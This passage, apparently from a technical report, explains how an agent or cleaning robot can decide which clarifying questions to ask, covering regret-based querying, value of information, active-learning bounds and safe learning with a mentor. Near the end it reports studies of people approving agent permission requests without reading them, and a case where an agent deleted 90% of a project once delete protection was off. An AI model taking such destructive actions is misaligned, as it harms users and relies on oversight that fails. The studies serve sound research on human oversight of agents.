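Information gain can also favour questions whose answers wouldn't affect the agent's choice. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but wouldn't help the agent choose, while asking when the traveller has to arrive might settle the choice.

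The same thing happens when a robot learns weights. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car and compared them with a user's true preferences. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many different weights produced nearly the same path. A robot may therefore ask several questions just to distinguish sets of weights that would make it drive the same way.

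Wilde and colleagues instead choose questions by their effect on behaviour. Suppose path P is best under one plausible set of weights and path Q is best under another. The *regret* of taking P when the second set is correct is

cost of P under the second set / cost of Q under the second set.

The robot calculates this in both directions, adds the two results and multiplies the sum by the probability of each set of weights. It then shows the person the pair of paths with the highest score.

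In a driving simulation with four features, the regret-based method did about as well after ten questions as the information-gain rule from *Asking Easy Questions*. It did better than that rule when the researchers added more features, and in a test where a mobile robot had to learn how a user felt about 18 areas of a building. In the robot test, nearly all the regret-based runs found the user's preferred path within five questions. With information gain, the path was still about 15% worse than the best one, on average, after eight questions.

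All of these tests used simulated users, and the mobile robot had at most 32 candidate paths for each trip, so its test was fairly easy. Using a ratio could also mislead a cleaner, because a mistake that raises the loss from 1 to 2 gets the same score as one that raises it from 100 to 200. A cleaner should compare differences in loss instead.

### Asking without probabilities

A newly installed robot may have no probabilities worth trusting. *Minimax regret* requires only a range of possible values. For each plan, the system finds the values that would make the plan look worst compared with the best alternative. It then chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case regret:

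minimax regret = min over plans of [max over possible values of (value of the best plan − value of this plan)].

Suppose the robot finds a small tin and a large crate, and has only a range for how much their owners would mind losing them. The crate is more of a burden to keep because it takes up more room.

| Item | Loss if discarded | Cost of keeping | Worst regret if kept | Worst regret if discarded |
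|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | 0 to 100 | 2 | 2 | 98 |
| Crate | 0 to 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The robot has much less information about the tin, but keeping it would be wrong by at most 2 units. Either choice about the crate could be wrong by 5 units, so the robot should ask whether the owner would lose more than 5 units, or two and a half minutes, without the crate. It can then keep the crate if the answer is yes and discard it if the answer is no, with no regret in either case. Asking whether the owner would lose more than 50 units without the tin is less useful, because if the answer is no, the robot still keeps the tin and could still be wrong by 2 units.

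*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies this approach to problems in which each action affects later choices. The system asks whether the reward for an action in a particular situation is at least the midpoint of its current range, so each answer halves the range. To choose which reward to ask about, the system multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often that reward would come up, either in the current plan or in the plan that could outperform the current one by the most, and picks the reward with the largest result.

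In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the system found a plan it could prove was best after fewer than 100 questions on average, and it had a nearly optimal plan before the fiftieth. When it finished, 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. A simpler rule, which always halved the widest reward range, left 16% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources, with 900 combinations of situation and action, the system brought regret close to zero after 200 questions and asked about only 12% of the combinations.

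The simulated users in these tests always answered correctly. With real people, one wrong answer could permanently exclude the true value. Minimax regret also doesn't account for how unlikely the worst case is. Someone might have written an important phone number on a candy wrapper, so the loss from binning a wrapper could conceivably be 100 units. A robot that minimises its worst-case regret would therefore keep every wrapper until somebody ruled out that possibility.

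*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses minimax regret to choose which permissions an agent should ask for. The agent represents its surroundings as a list of features, such as whether a door is open. It knows that it may change some features and must leave others alone. If the user hasn't said anything about a feature, the agent treats it as off limits but can ask about it.

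Suppose a cleaning robot could reach some rubbish equally quickly by moving a chair or unplugging a lamp. If it already has permission to move the chair, it has no reason to ask about the lamp. If the chair is off limits, it might need permission to unplug the lamp to collect the rubbish at all. The method protects only the features on the designer's list, so if the designer leaves out the order of the papers on a desk, the robot may shuffle them without asking.

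### Clarifying questions from language-model agents

A request such as "tidy my project folder" has no fixed list of possible meanings, and an agent could ask countless questions about it. So designers often use a language model to suggest what the user might mean, what to ask and how the user might answer.

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) measure how ambiguous a request is by simulating the user. A language model writes a clarifying question and generates ten possible answers to it. Their method groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. For the request "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the simulated user meant awards won in 80% of the answers and nominations in 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

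This is meant to separate ambiguity from ignorance. A model that knows nothing about Whitney Houston will be unsure how many awards she won, but asking the user what they meant won't help.

When GPT-3 could ask for clarification on only 10% of a set of factual questions, this method achieved 17% of the improvement that came from clarifying all of them. Choosing questions at random would achieve 10%, but with a small Llama 2 model the method achieved only 6%. Zhang and Choi measured how well it identified the requests that clarification would improve, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six combinations of model and task, it scored between 0.50 and 0.63. The clarifications came from a system that already knew the possible meanings, so a real agent would probably gain less.

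Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, look at the details an agent needs before it can use a tool, such as which file to open. Their agent lists the possible tool calls, gives each a probability and scores a question by its *expected value of perfect information*:

EVPI(*q*) = average over answers of (highest probability after the answer) − highest probability now.

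Suppose the user wants to delete one of four files, all equally likely. A question that narrows the choice to two files raises the agent's chance of picking the right one from 25% to 50%, so it scores 0.25. Asking "which file?" raises the chance to 100%, so it scores 0.75. The agent also subtracts a penalty from a question's score if it has already asked about the same detail.

On ambiguous requests, the agent achieved 7–39% higher task coverage than agents that relied on prompting or simpler measures of uncertainty, and it asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. But its score treats all wrong tool calls as equally bad, so it gives a question the same value whether the agent is about to open a file or delete it.

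In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) take the stakes into account. In one of their tests, an agent earns 1 point for guessing an animal correctly and 10 for diagnosing an illness correctly. If it is 85% confident in both cases, becoming certain would gain it an average of 0.15 points for the animal and 1.5 for the illness, yet an agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 90% would treat the two cases alike. Their agent asks only when the expected gain from an answer, called the value of information, exceeds the penalty for asking. Across four kinds of task and several penalty sizes, it matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those alternatives by hand.

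Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared value of information with rules that only reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, versions of their system that used information gain or an entropy threshold gave answers of similar quality, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as the value-of-information version.

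Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested their system on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, the system satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, the system did about as well as an agent that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. Language models simulated the users in the factual test, and the researchers note that they still need to test the system on real people.

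Their system asked less when users could correct its answers afterwards, because acting and waiting for a correction was often as good as asking first. By the same reasoning, a cleaner could put a cable on the shelf without asking, but could not send it to the crusher without asking, because a correction would come too late.

An answer is also less useful if the agent doesn't use it well, so Huang and colleagues measure how an answer affects the results of the agent they are training. From the same point in a conversation, they run the agent several times after it asks a particular question and several times without it, then compare the average results. The agent can still ask its own questions in both sets of runs, so the difference measures what the extra question adds. A second, smaller model learns to predict this difference and decides when the agent should ask, while the agent learns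 to use the answers better.

With a small language model, Qwen3-4B, this approach had the highest average score in all ten test settings, and in travel planning it beat the next best method by 13.2 percentage points. A method that used a simpler estimate of the value of information, and asked when that estimate was high, raised the travel planning score from 26.7% to 49.2% but lowered the score on another task in the same collection from 49.1% to 39.0%. Training the first approach requires a simulator that can replay the same conversation with the same user goal many times, which a designer can't do with a real office worker.

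### One question at a time or a plan

All of these systems choose the next question without planning a full sequence of questions. This can fail when two answers are useful only together. Suppose a box might belong to Ana or Ben, and each has an independent 10% chance of wanting it. A false discard is a loss of 100 units, and a false keep is a loss of 4 because the box is bulky. There is an 81% chance that neither wants the box, so keeping it loses 3.24 units on average.

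If the robot asks only Ana and she says no, there is still a 10% chance that Ben wants the box. That chance is too high for the robot to throw the box away, so it keeps the box whatever Ana answers, and asking her has zero value. Asking only Ben also has zero value. A robot that looks only one question ahead will therefore ask neither of them.

But suppose the robot plans to ask Ana and then, if she says no, to ask Ben. It will ask 1.9 questions on average and always make the right decision. The plan saves 3.24 units and the questions use up 1.9, so the robot is better off by 1.34.

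Longer plans quickly become impractical. There are about 71 billion ways to choose and order five of the 150 doubtful items, even before the robot considers the possible answers. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) makes the same point about dialogue systems, where calculating the value of information exactly requires considering every possible sequence of observations.

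Choosing one question at a time is safer with information gain. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of questions and no sampling errors, a robot that chooses this way can get at least 95% of the information from the best possible sequence by asking about three times as many questions as that sequence contains. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question adds no more information on average after other questions than it would have added at the start. For the same reason, their robot can stop as soon as no question provides enough information to justify asking it, though someone has to decide how much is enough.

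Information doesn't always have diminishing returns. Asking Ben about the box is worth nothing at first, but 3.6 units once Ana has said no. A designer can allow for this by adding a few short plans to the list of possible questions. The robot could then treat "Ask Ana, then Ben if she says no" as one question that costs 1.9 units and compare it with questions about other items.

The robot should also use any evidence it can get without asking. Bıyık and colleagues (2020) prove that a robot gains the most information by collecting people's demonstrations first and asking for comparisons afterwards. The demonstrations give it a rough idea of what the person wants, and it can then ask about whatever is still unclear. A cleaning robot should therefore look at what Ana has already put in her bin before asking her anything. But people don't always want a robot to act as they do. The paper cites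 research suggesting that people prefer a self-driving car to be more cautious than they are, and Ana may likewise want a robot to be more careful with her papers than she is.

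## How many questions are needed

The number of questions a robot needs depends largely on how the wanted items are spread among the unwanted ones. The robot can sometimes sort a thousand items with ten answers, but with a less favorable spread it may have to ask about nearly all of them, however well it chooses its questions.

In the good case, the robot can rank the items. Suppose it can sort Ana's 1,023 old printouts from newest to oldest. She wants only those from after a certain date, but the robot doesn't know the date. The boundary could fall in 1,024 places, counting both ends of the pile. The robot asks about the middle printout, the 512th. If Ana wants it, she also wants everything newer, so the boundary must be further down. If she doesn't, it must be further up. This method, called *binary search*, halves the number of possible places with each answer, so ten answers are enough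 to find the boundary, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

A system that learned from randomly chosen printouts would need far more answers. As Dasgupta explains in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, the number of labels needed to get the share of misclassified items below ε is proportional to 1/ε with random labels, but to log(1/ε) with binary search. Ignoring constants, lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.1% takes 1,000 random labels instead of 100, but only 10 search questions instead of 7. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) still uses this as the standard example of how active learning can reduce *label complexity*, the number of labels a system requests.

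### Wrong answers and untidy rankings

Binary search can't recover from a wrong answer because it never returns to a half it has ruled out. Suppose Ana wants the newest 800 printouts but mistakenly says no to the 512th. The robot then searches only the newer half, where she correctly says yes every time, and it concludes that she wants the newest 511. It throws away 289 printouts she wanted, and none of her later answers reveals the mistake.

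If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right 60% of the time. The robot could ask each question twice, and a third time if the first two answers differ. That raises the chance of success to 93% and takes about 21 answers. But someone who has misremembered a printout will probably misremember it again, so asking about the next printout in the pile is a better check than repeating the question.

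The ranking may also be imperfect. Ana might want a few old printouts and have no use for some new ones, so that no cutoff date fits all her choices. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that the exponential saving usually disappears when no available rule fits perfectly. But Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that choosing the questions always helps, and that the main term in the number of labels shrinks in proportion to the error rate of the best rule. Again leaving out constants, an active learner needs roughly a twentieth as many labels as a passive one if the best cutoff date misclassifies 5% of the printouts, and about a quarter as many if it misclassifies 25%.

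A system can manage with far fewer questions if it may leave some items undecided. The algorithm in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) regains an exponential saving in questions this way. It abstains only on items whose labels are close to a coin toss, such as Ana's old pens, so it doesn't use questions on them. A cleaner can abstain by leaving the pens where they are.

### One keepsake among a thousand scraps

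Suppose a box holds 1,024 scraps of paper, one of which is a keepsake that the robot can't tell from the rest. If the robot asks about one scrap at a time, each "no" rules out only that scrap, and finding the keepsake takes about 512 questions on average. The first question yields about a hundredth of a bit of information. But if Ana can answer "is it in this half?", ten questions are enough.

If the robot can only ask about single scraps, no method of choosing the next scrap can help, because every scrap is an equally good choice. Dasgupta describes such cases as a star, with the rule "everything is rubbish" at the centre and a spoke leading to each rule that makes an exception for one scrap. Each answer of "rubbish" removes one spoke. If the robot doesn't know whether the box contains a keepsake, it has to ask about all 1,024 scraps to be sure that it doesn't.

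Dasgupta measures a problem's difficulty by the share of remaining disagreements between rules that a good question is certain to remove. This share is half for the dated printouts and about one in a thousand for the scraps. The number of labels needed is roughly one divided by this share, times a factor that depends on how complex the rules are.

Many real piles fall between these extremes. Ana might want only the printouts from one project, which form a block somewhere in the middle of the pile. The robot can ask about random printouts until it finds one in the block, then use a binary search to find each end. Finding the block takes about 20 questions if it contains 50 of 1,000 printouts, and about 170 if it contains 5. Finding both ends never takes more than about 20 more.

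A robot that throws away the whole box of scraps classifies 99.9% of them correctly without asking anything. By the usual measure it has learned almost perfectly, but it has destroyed the only scrap that mattered. With the office figures, losing the keepsake is a loss of 100 units, and keeping the whole box is a loss of over 2,000. Searching one scrap at a time uses about 512 units, so it makes sense only if the keepsake is worth more than four hours of somebody's time. Ten questions that each rule out half the remaining scraps would use only 10 units if each took half a minute, but looking through the first 512 scraps would take longer than that.

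### Asking about a whole pile

The robot could instead show Ana everything it plans to throw away and ask whether she wants to keep any of it. She could then keep her souvenir concert programme, which would go in the bin under every rule the robot was considering.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) studies requests like this. Its system can ask a person to label one item or to search for an item that every rule still under consideration gets wrong. It starts with the simplest rule, such as "everything is rubbish", and asks for a counterexample. If the person finds one, the system moves to the simplest set of rules that fits all the answers so far. It then asks about single items to narrow that set down before requesting another search.

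Once Ana has pointed to one printout from her project, the robot can skip the slow first stage of looking for a block of wanted printouts and do only the two binary searches. If she wants three separate blocks and the robot needs an error rate below 1%, it asks her to search at most about ten times, in addition to asking about single items.

The theory assumes that if a search finds nothing, there is nothing to find. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that even a deliberate search can miss things. For example, someone searching for a penguin by image tags will miss it if nobody has tagged it. Ana can likewise miss a keepsake in a full box. Searching also takes longer than answering a question about one item, so the algorithm uses single-item questions wherever they are good enough.

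Having people look through a batch of items can be worthwhile even when asking about each item is not. In the office, asking about 250 wrappers one by one would use 250 units to prevent an expected loss of 50. Suppose the robot knows which desk each wrapper came from, and people look through their own, spending about a second on each wrapper. That takes about four minutes, or 8 units. Even if they notice only four out of five wanted items, they prevent a loss of 40 units. But if the robot doesn't know whose wrappers they are and all 20 people look through the whole bag, they use 167 units, over three times the loss they could prevent.

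People can also give more informative answers than yes or no. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compared systems that learned a person's priorities from choices between two options. Systems that treated indecision as evidence converged on the true priorities much faster than those that ignored it. If Ana can't decide between two arrangements of her desk, the robot learns that she values them about equally, which a forced choice would hide.

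### The fewest answers that could be enough

After *n* yes-or-no answers, a robot can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, whatever method it uses, because there are at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of replies. Lecture notes from the University of Washington present the argument as a tree in which each question is a fork and each possibility needs its own leaf. A tree with *N* leaves has at least one path with log₂ *N* or more forks.

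There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 20 wanted items from 400. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 111, so a robot that knows only how many items people want needs at least 111 answers to identify them all.

The robot's prior lowers this limit. The uncertainty about every item in the three groups adds up to about 79 bits, so the robot needs at least that many answers on average. This sum treats the items as independent and doesn't fix the total at 20. Under the same assumptions, a robot that gave every item a 5% chance of being wanted would need 115.

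| Group | Items | Questions about single items | Questions about batches, on average | Information limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrappers and similar | 250 | 250 | 5 | 5.2 bits |
| Loose cables, old pens | 100 | 100 | 32 | 30.7 bits |
| Half-used notebooks | 50 | 50 | 44 | 42.8 bits |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 81 | 78.7 bits |

Asking about items one at a time takes far more answers than the limit because most of the answers are predictable. Asking about one wrapper yields 0.02 bits on average, while asking whether anyone wants anything in a bag of 250 wrappers yields 0.97. For the cables and pens, the robot can ask about 16 at a time. If nobody wants any of them, it moves on to the next batch. Otherwise it finds the first wanted item with four more questions, each halving the remaining candidates, and then continues with the items after it. People want notebooks much more often, so the robot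 should ask about those in pairs.

The table counts answers but not the time each one takes. Its counts apply only when one person can answer for everything in a batch, so in a shared office the robot would have to sort the items by owner first. Finding the best questions can also be difficult. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that may use more questions than the best possible method, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. Doing better in general is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists.

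The robot needs fewer answers if it is allowed to make some mistakes, because any selection close enough to the correct one will do. With Ana's printouts, the robot could stop after seven questions, when the boundary has eight possible places left, and keep the seven printouts it is still unsure about.

If an item is wanted with probability *p* and an error rate *D* below *p* is acceptable, the information required falls from *H*(*p*) to *H*(*p*) − *H*(*D*), where *H* is the entropy used earlier. Suppose four mistakes among the 400 items are acceptable. The robot can throw away the wrappers without asking, which causes half a mistake on average. That leaves 3.5 mistakes for the other 150 items, an error rate of 2.3%. The limit then falls from 79 bits to about 50.

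This formula treats losing a notebook and needlessly keeping a pen as equally bad, so a designer should set separate limits for the two errors. If a robot throws away the wrappers and keeps the notebooks without asking about either, it needs only the 31 bits for the cables and pens. It keeps about 36 unwanted notebooks but loses only half a wanted item on average.

### When one mistake is too many

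A robot that works every night makes a long series of decisions, and a small risk in each of them adds up. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analysed this problem for mistakes that nobody can repair, which they call catastrophes whatever their size. In each round, the agent either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ is the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake in that round, if none has happened already. Over *T* rounds the agent tries to maximise

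μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of never making one. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

Most learning theory adds up payoffs instead of multiplying them. The agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of a good policy, and the usual aim is for the average regret per round to approach zero. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million meets that standard, since its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But if each mistake destroys a keepsake, the agent has destroyed 1,000 keepsakes by the millionth round. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total regret, the gap between the product of the mentor's payoffs and the product of the agent's, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the agent to ask about a shrinking share of its decisions.

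Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose share of questions shrinks to zero can meet a situation in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its mentor never would. In the version published in 2025, they describe the only alternative as asking "at a linear rate". For a cleaner that finds 400 stray items a night, a fixed share of 5% would mean 20 questions every night for as long as it worked.

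The proof divides the possible situations into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk. The safe action varies unpredictably from section to section, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent in any other. With a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong about half the time in those, or about 450,000 times in all. If risk changes as quickly between situations as the proof allows, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of surviving all 450,000 wrong guesses is about 1 in 77,000.

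The proof needs more sections than questions, but fewer sections than rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that an agent that guessed wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

### What makes safe learning possible

The agent can succeed if it knows a set of rules that includes the mentor's and that set is simple enough to learn. Researchers measure simplicity in two ways. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest group of items that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules that keep everything newer than some date have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them keeps the older of two printouts and discards the newer. The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the items can force on the best learner. For date rules it is infinite if dates can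 be divided without limit, since the opponent can always present an item from the middle of the range still in doubt and make either answer wrong.

The positive theorem covers rules with a finite Littlestone dimension. It also covers rules with a finite VC dimension if the situations are spread out enough that an opponent cannot choose each one precisely.

The theorem also requires *local generalisation*. If *x* is the current situation and *x*′ an earlier one, then copying the mentor's action from *x*′ may change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

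*L* × distance between *x* and *x*′,

where *L* is a constant. (It is not the loss from a false discard, which has the same letter in the office example.) What was safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a very similar one.

The agent keeps a weight for each candidate rule and acts on a rule chosen at random according to the weights. Occasionally it asks the mentor, then lowers the weights of the rules that gave a different answer. This method, called Hedge, limits how often the agent does something the mentor wouldn't. The agent also asks before taking any action it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation, which limits the risk of each mistake.

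Multiplying the limit on the number of mistakes by the limit on the risk of each gives a limit on the total risk, which shrinks to zero. The agent doesn't need too many questions because a limited space can hold only so many situations that are far apart. The agent never observes its payoffs, so the theorem doesn't depend on complaints from people who may not know that a robot threw something away.

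Avoiding catastrophe doesn't make an agent useful, and some actions, such as deleting a user's settings file, affect every later decision. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world they can't reset. It compares the agent's whole run with the run the mentor would have had from the same start, so an agent that ruins its surroundings gets no credit for then doing as well as the damage allows.

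The proof first converts an algorithm that sees every correct answer into one that sees only some, then adds requests for help in unfamiliar situations, and finally shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this way also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The last step separates the agent's shortfall into the part that comes from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have and the part that comes from choosing worse actions in the situations it does reach.

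The guarantee is weak when situations have many features. The bound on the number of questions grows as *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* is the number of features. Leaving out constants, this allows about 32,000 questions in a million decisions with one feature, and about 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent some examples in advance would greatly reduce the number of questions.

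A still stricter standard requires the agent to be certain of the right action whenever it doesn't ask. In *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning*, Hanneke, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that the *eluder dimension* of the possible rules determines the smallest number of questions such an agent needs. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest series of situations in which no answer follows from the earlier answers.

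By this measure, even Ana's dated printouts are difficult. Suppose they reach the robot one at a time, newest first, and it must decide about each before seeing the next. Even if it knows she wants one printout, it can't be sure whether she wants the next, older one. If she wants them all, it has to ask 1,023 questions. Ten are enough only if the robot can wait for the whole pile and start in the middle. A shelf for setting things aside can therefore reduce the number of questions as well as the harm from mistakes.

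### When nobody can answer

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has no mentor. It can either follow a policy it already has or abstain. Abstaining is always safe, but the agent earns nothing and learns nothing. If it follows the policy, it can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that its policy works in familiar situations, and that results change gradually as situations become less familiar.

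An agent that always tries its policy in the first round to learn from the result has a provably infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Caution also has a limit, because an agent that meets only very unfamiliar situations has no safe way to find out whether its policy works there. The proposed algorithm therefore acts only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and stops acting in any part of that region where the results have been bad. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead of it.

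A cleaner could follow the first half of this advice by keeping anything unlike the items it recognizes. The second half requires it to see the results of its actions, but it rarely learns that someone misses a keepsake it threw away.

Software agents can exercise some of this caution when instructed to. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes an experiment with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks. Telling the models precisely when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not compare this instruction with a general reminder to be careful, so the option to quit may not have caused the whole improvement.

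### Which assumptions hold for keepsakes and files

The example of the keepsake among the scraps shows that local generalisation is the assumption that matters most. The example's rules are extremely easy to learn by the usual measures. Their Littlestone dimension is 1, because a learner that calls every scrap rubbish makes at most one mistake. But that mistake destroys the keepsake. The theorems guarantee its safety only if local generalisation holds, and here it fails because the keepsake looks just like the rubbish and losing it is far worse. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalisation, a simple set of rules isn't enough to avoid catastrophe.

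They answer that the description of a situation can include anything relevant, not just appearance. If the risk of cancer jumped when a spot on an X-ray grew from 3 to 3.1 millimetres, a good description would treat the two sizes as very different. Similarly, a description of a mug could include that it belonged to Ana's grandmother. But the robot can't see who owned the mug, and would usually have to ask Ana.

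Computers record much more about the history of files. An agent can check who created a file, when someone last opened it, which programs use it and whether an identical copy exists elsewhere. File names are a poor guide to similarity, since "syllabus_FINAL" and "syllabus_FINAL_old" have nearly the same name, but losing one may be much worse than losing the other. An agent that measures similarity by what files contain, how they are used and whether copies exist is more likely to satisfy the assumption.

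The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations, and the theorems assume it measures distances perfectly. In another experiment that Plaut describes, an agent learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers tested several ways for the agent to detect the change and hand control to an expert. Some of the more sophisticated detectors did no better than handing over at random.

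The theorems also assume that the mentor is always available and has a policy that doesn't change. But Ana may be on holiday, and what she wants to keep may change when a project ends. The theorems guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor, so if a colleague answers for Ana and is careless with her letters, the robot can learn to be just as careless.

For most files, a designer can avoid relying on these assumptions by having the system keep a copy of whatever the agent deletes. A wrong deletion can then be undone, and the agent can learn from it with far fewer questions. Copies don't help with actions such as sending an email, and nobody can copy a keepsake. A robot can keep the keepsake on a shelf for a while, but it should ask Ana to look through the shelf before emptying it.

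## Getting reliable answers without exhausting the person

The calculations so far have counted half a minute for each question and assumed that every answer is right. Both assumptions make asking look better than it is. Ana also has to stop what she is doing and find her place again afterwards, and if the robot asks too often, she may start answering without looking. It will then throw away things she wanted because she seemed to approve.

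### What an interruption costs

*Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a robot's questions disturb the person it is helping. Each of 30 students walked to one of four workstations while trying to remember ten words, and a robot had to bring the right pen for that station. In 15 trials the robot asked where the student was going, and in one it asked nothing.

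The students remembered about 75% of the words whether or not the robot asked a question, but they rated it as significantly less helpful when it asked. They found the open question "What station are you going to?" significantly more distracting than no question, which wasn't true of the yes-or-no questions. The differences were often less than a point on a five-point scale, and each exchange took only about five seconds. The trial without a question always came first, so some of the irritation may have come from repeating the task.

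People answer a fair number of questions when the answers help a system find a product. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), 21 crowd workers answered a median of 12 questions per product, and 71% said they were willing to answer between 10 and 20. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), the median was 7. If 20 people split the questions about the office's 150 doubtful items equally, each would answer seven or eight. But if Ana owns 30 of the cables, she will get far more, and she has less reason to be patient than a study participant.

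### Approving without reading

Security researchers noticed long ago that people stop reading requests they see often. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that few users pay attention to the permissions a program requests when they install it, and that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit.

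The same thing happens with AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. A separate experiment tested for carelessness by changing the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

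The testers' own files were not at risk, which may explain some of the carelessness. Those who approved everything quickly may also have reached their fiftieth request sooner, so fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. And Anthropic published the results to support replacing most approvals with an automated check.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One of the seven was the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 12 approved the deletion.

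Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including deletion. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but it didn't make people more careful. Of the 29 who saw the request to delete the timesheet, 17 approved it. The other six didn't see it because they had chosen "allow" or "never" for deletions. Even if all six had seen it and refused, the approval rate would have been 49%, compared with 35% in the group that was asked about every action.

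Some users give up on approvals altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users had let the agent approve its own actions. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another 31 reports, some of which overlap with the 80, the approval request contained too little information. For example, a user who approves the command "python3 setup.py" approves whatever that script does, including any deletions.

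Experienced users rely less on approving individual actions and more on interrupting the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same Anthropic study, reports that this share is over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, and that the rate of interruptions rises from 5% to about 9%. Interrupting works well when a program is heading in the wrong direction, but it comes too late if the agent has already put a notebook in the crusher.

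Careless approvals also mislead a system that learns from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If Ana takes one second to approve throwing away her fortieth item of the evening, the robot shouldn't treat that as strong evidence that she doesn't want similar items.

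### What wrong answers do to the thresholds

Suppose people mistakenly call a wanted item rubbish with probability *e*, but never mistake rubbish for something they want. If the robot does as they say, asking has an expected cost of

*c* + *e* × *pL*.

With the usual office costs and an error rate of 5%, asking costs 1 + 5*p*. That is less than discarding, which costs 100*p*, when *p* is above about 1.05%, and less than keeping, which costs 2(1 − *p*), when *p* is below 1/7, or about 14%. With perfect answers, this upper limit was 50%.

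The lower threshold hardly moves because even a careless answer is much safer than throwing the item away without asking. The upper threshold falls a long way because asking can now lead the robot to destroy an item, a risk it avoids by keeping the item. The robot should therefore stop asking about the notebooks, which have a 28% chance of being wanted, and keep them.

The table shows the total loss for the 400 stray items under three policies, all of which throw away the wrappers without asking.

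| Policy for the other 150 items | Questions | No wrong answers | 5% wrong | 15% wrong |
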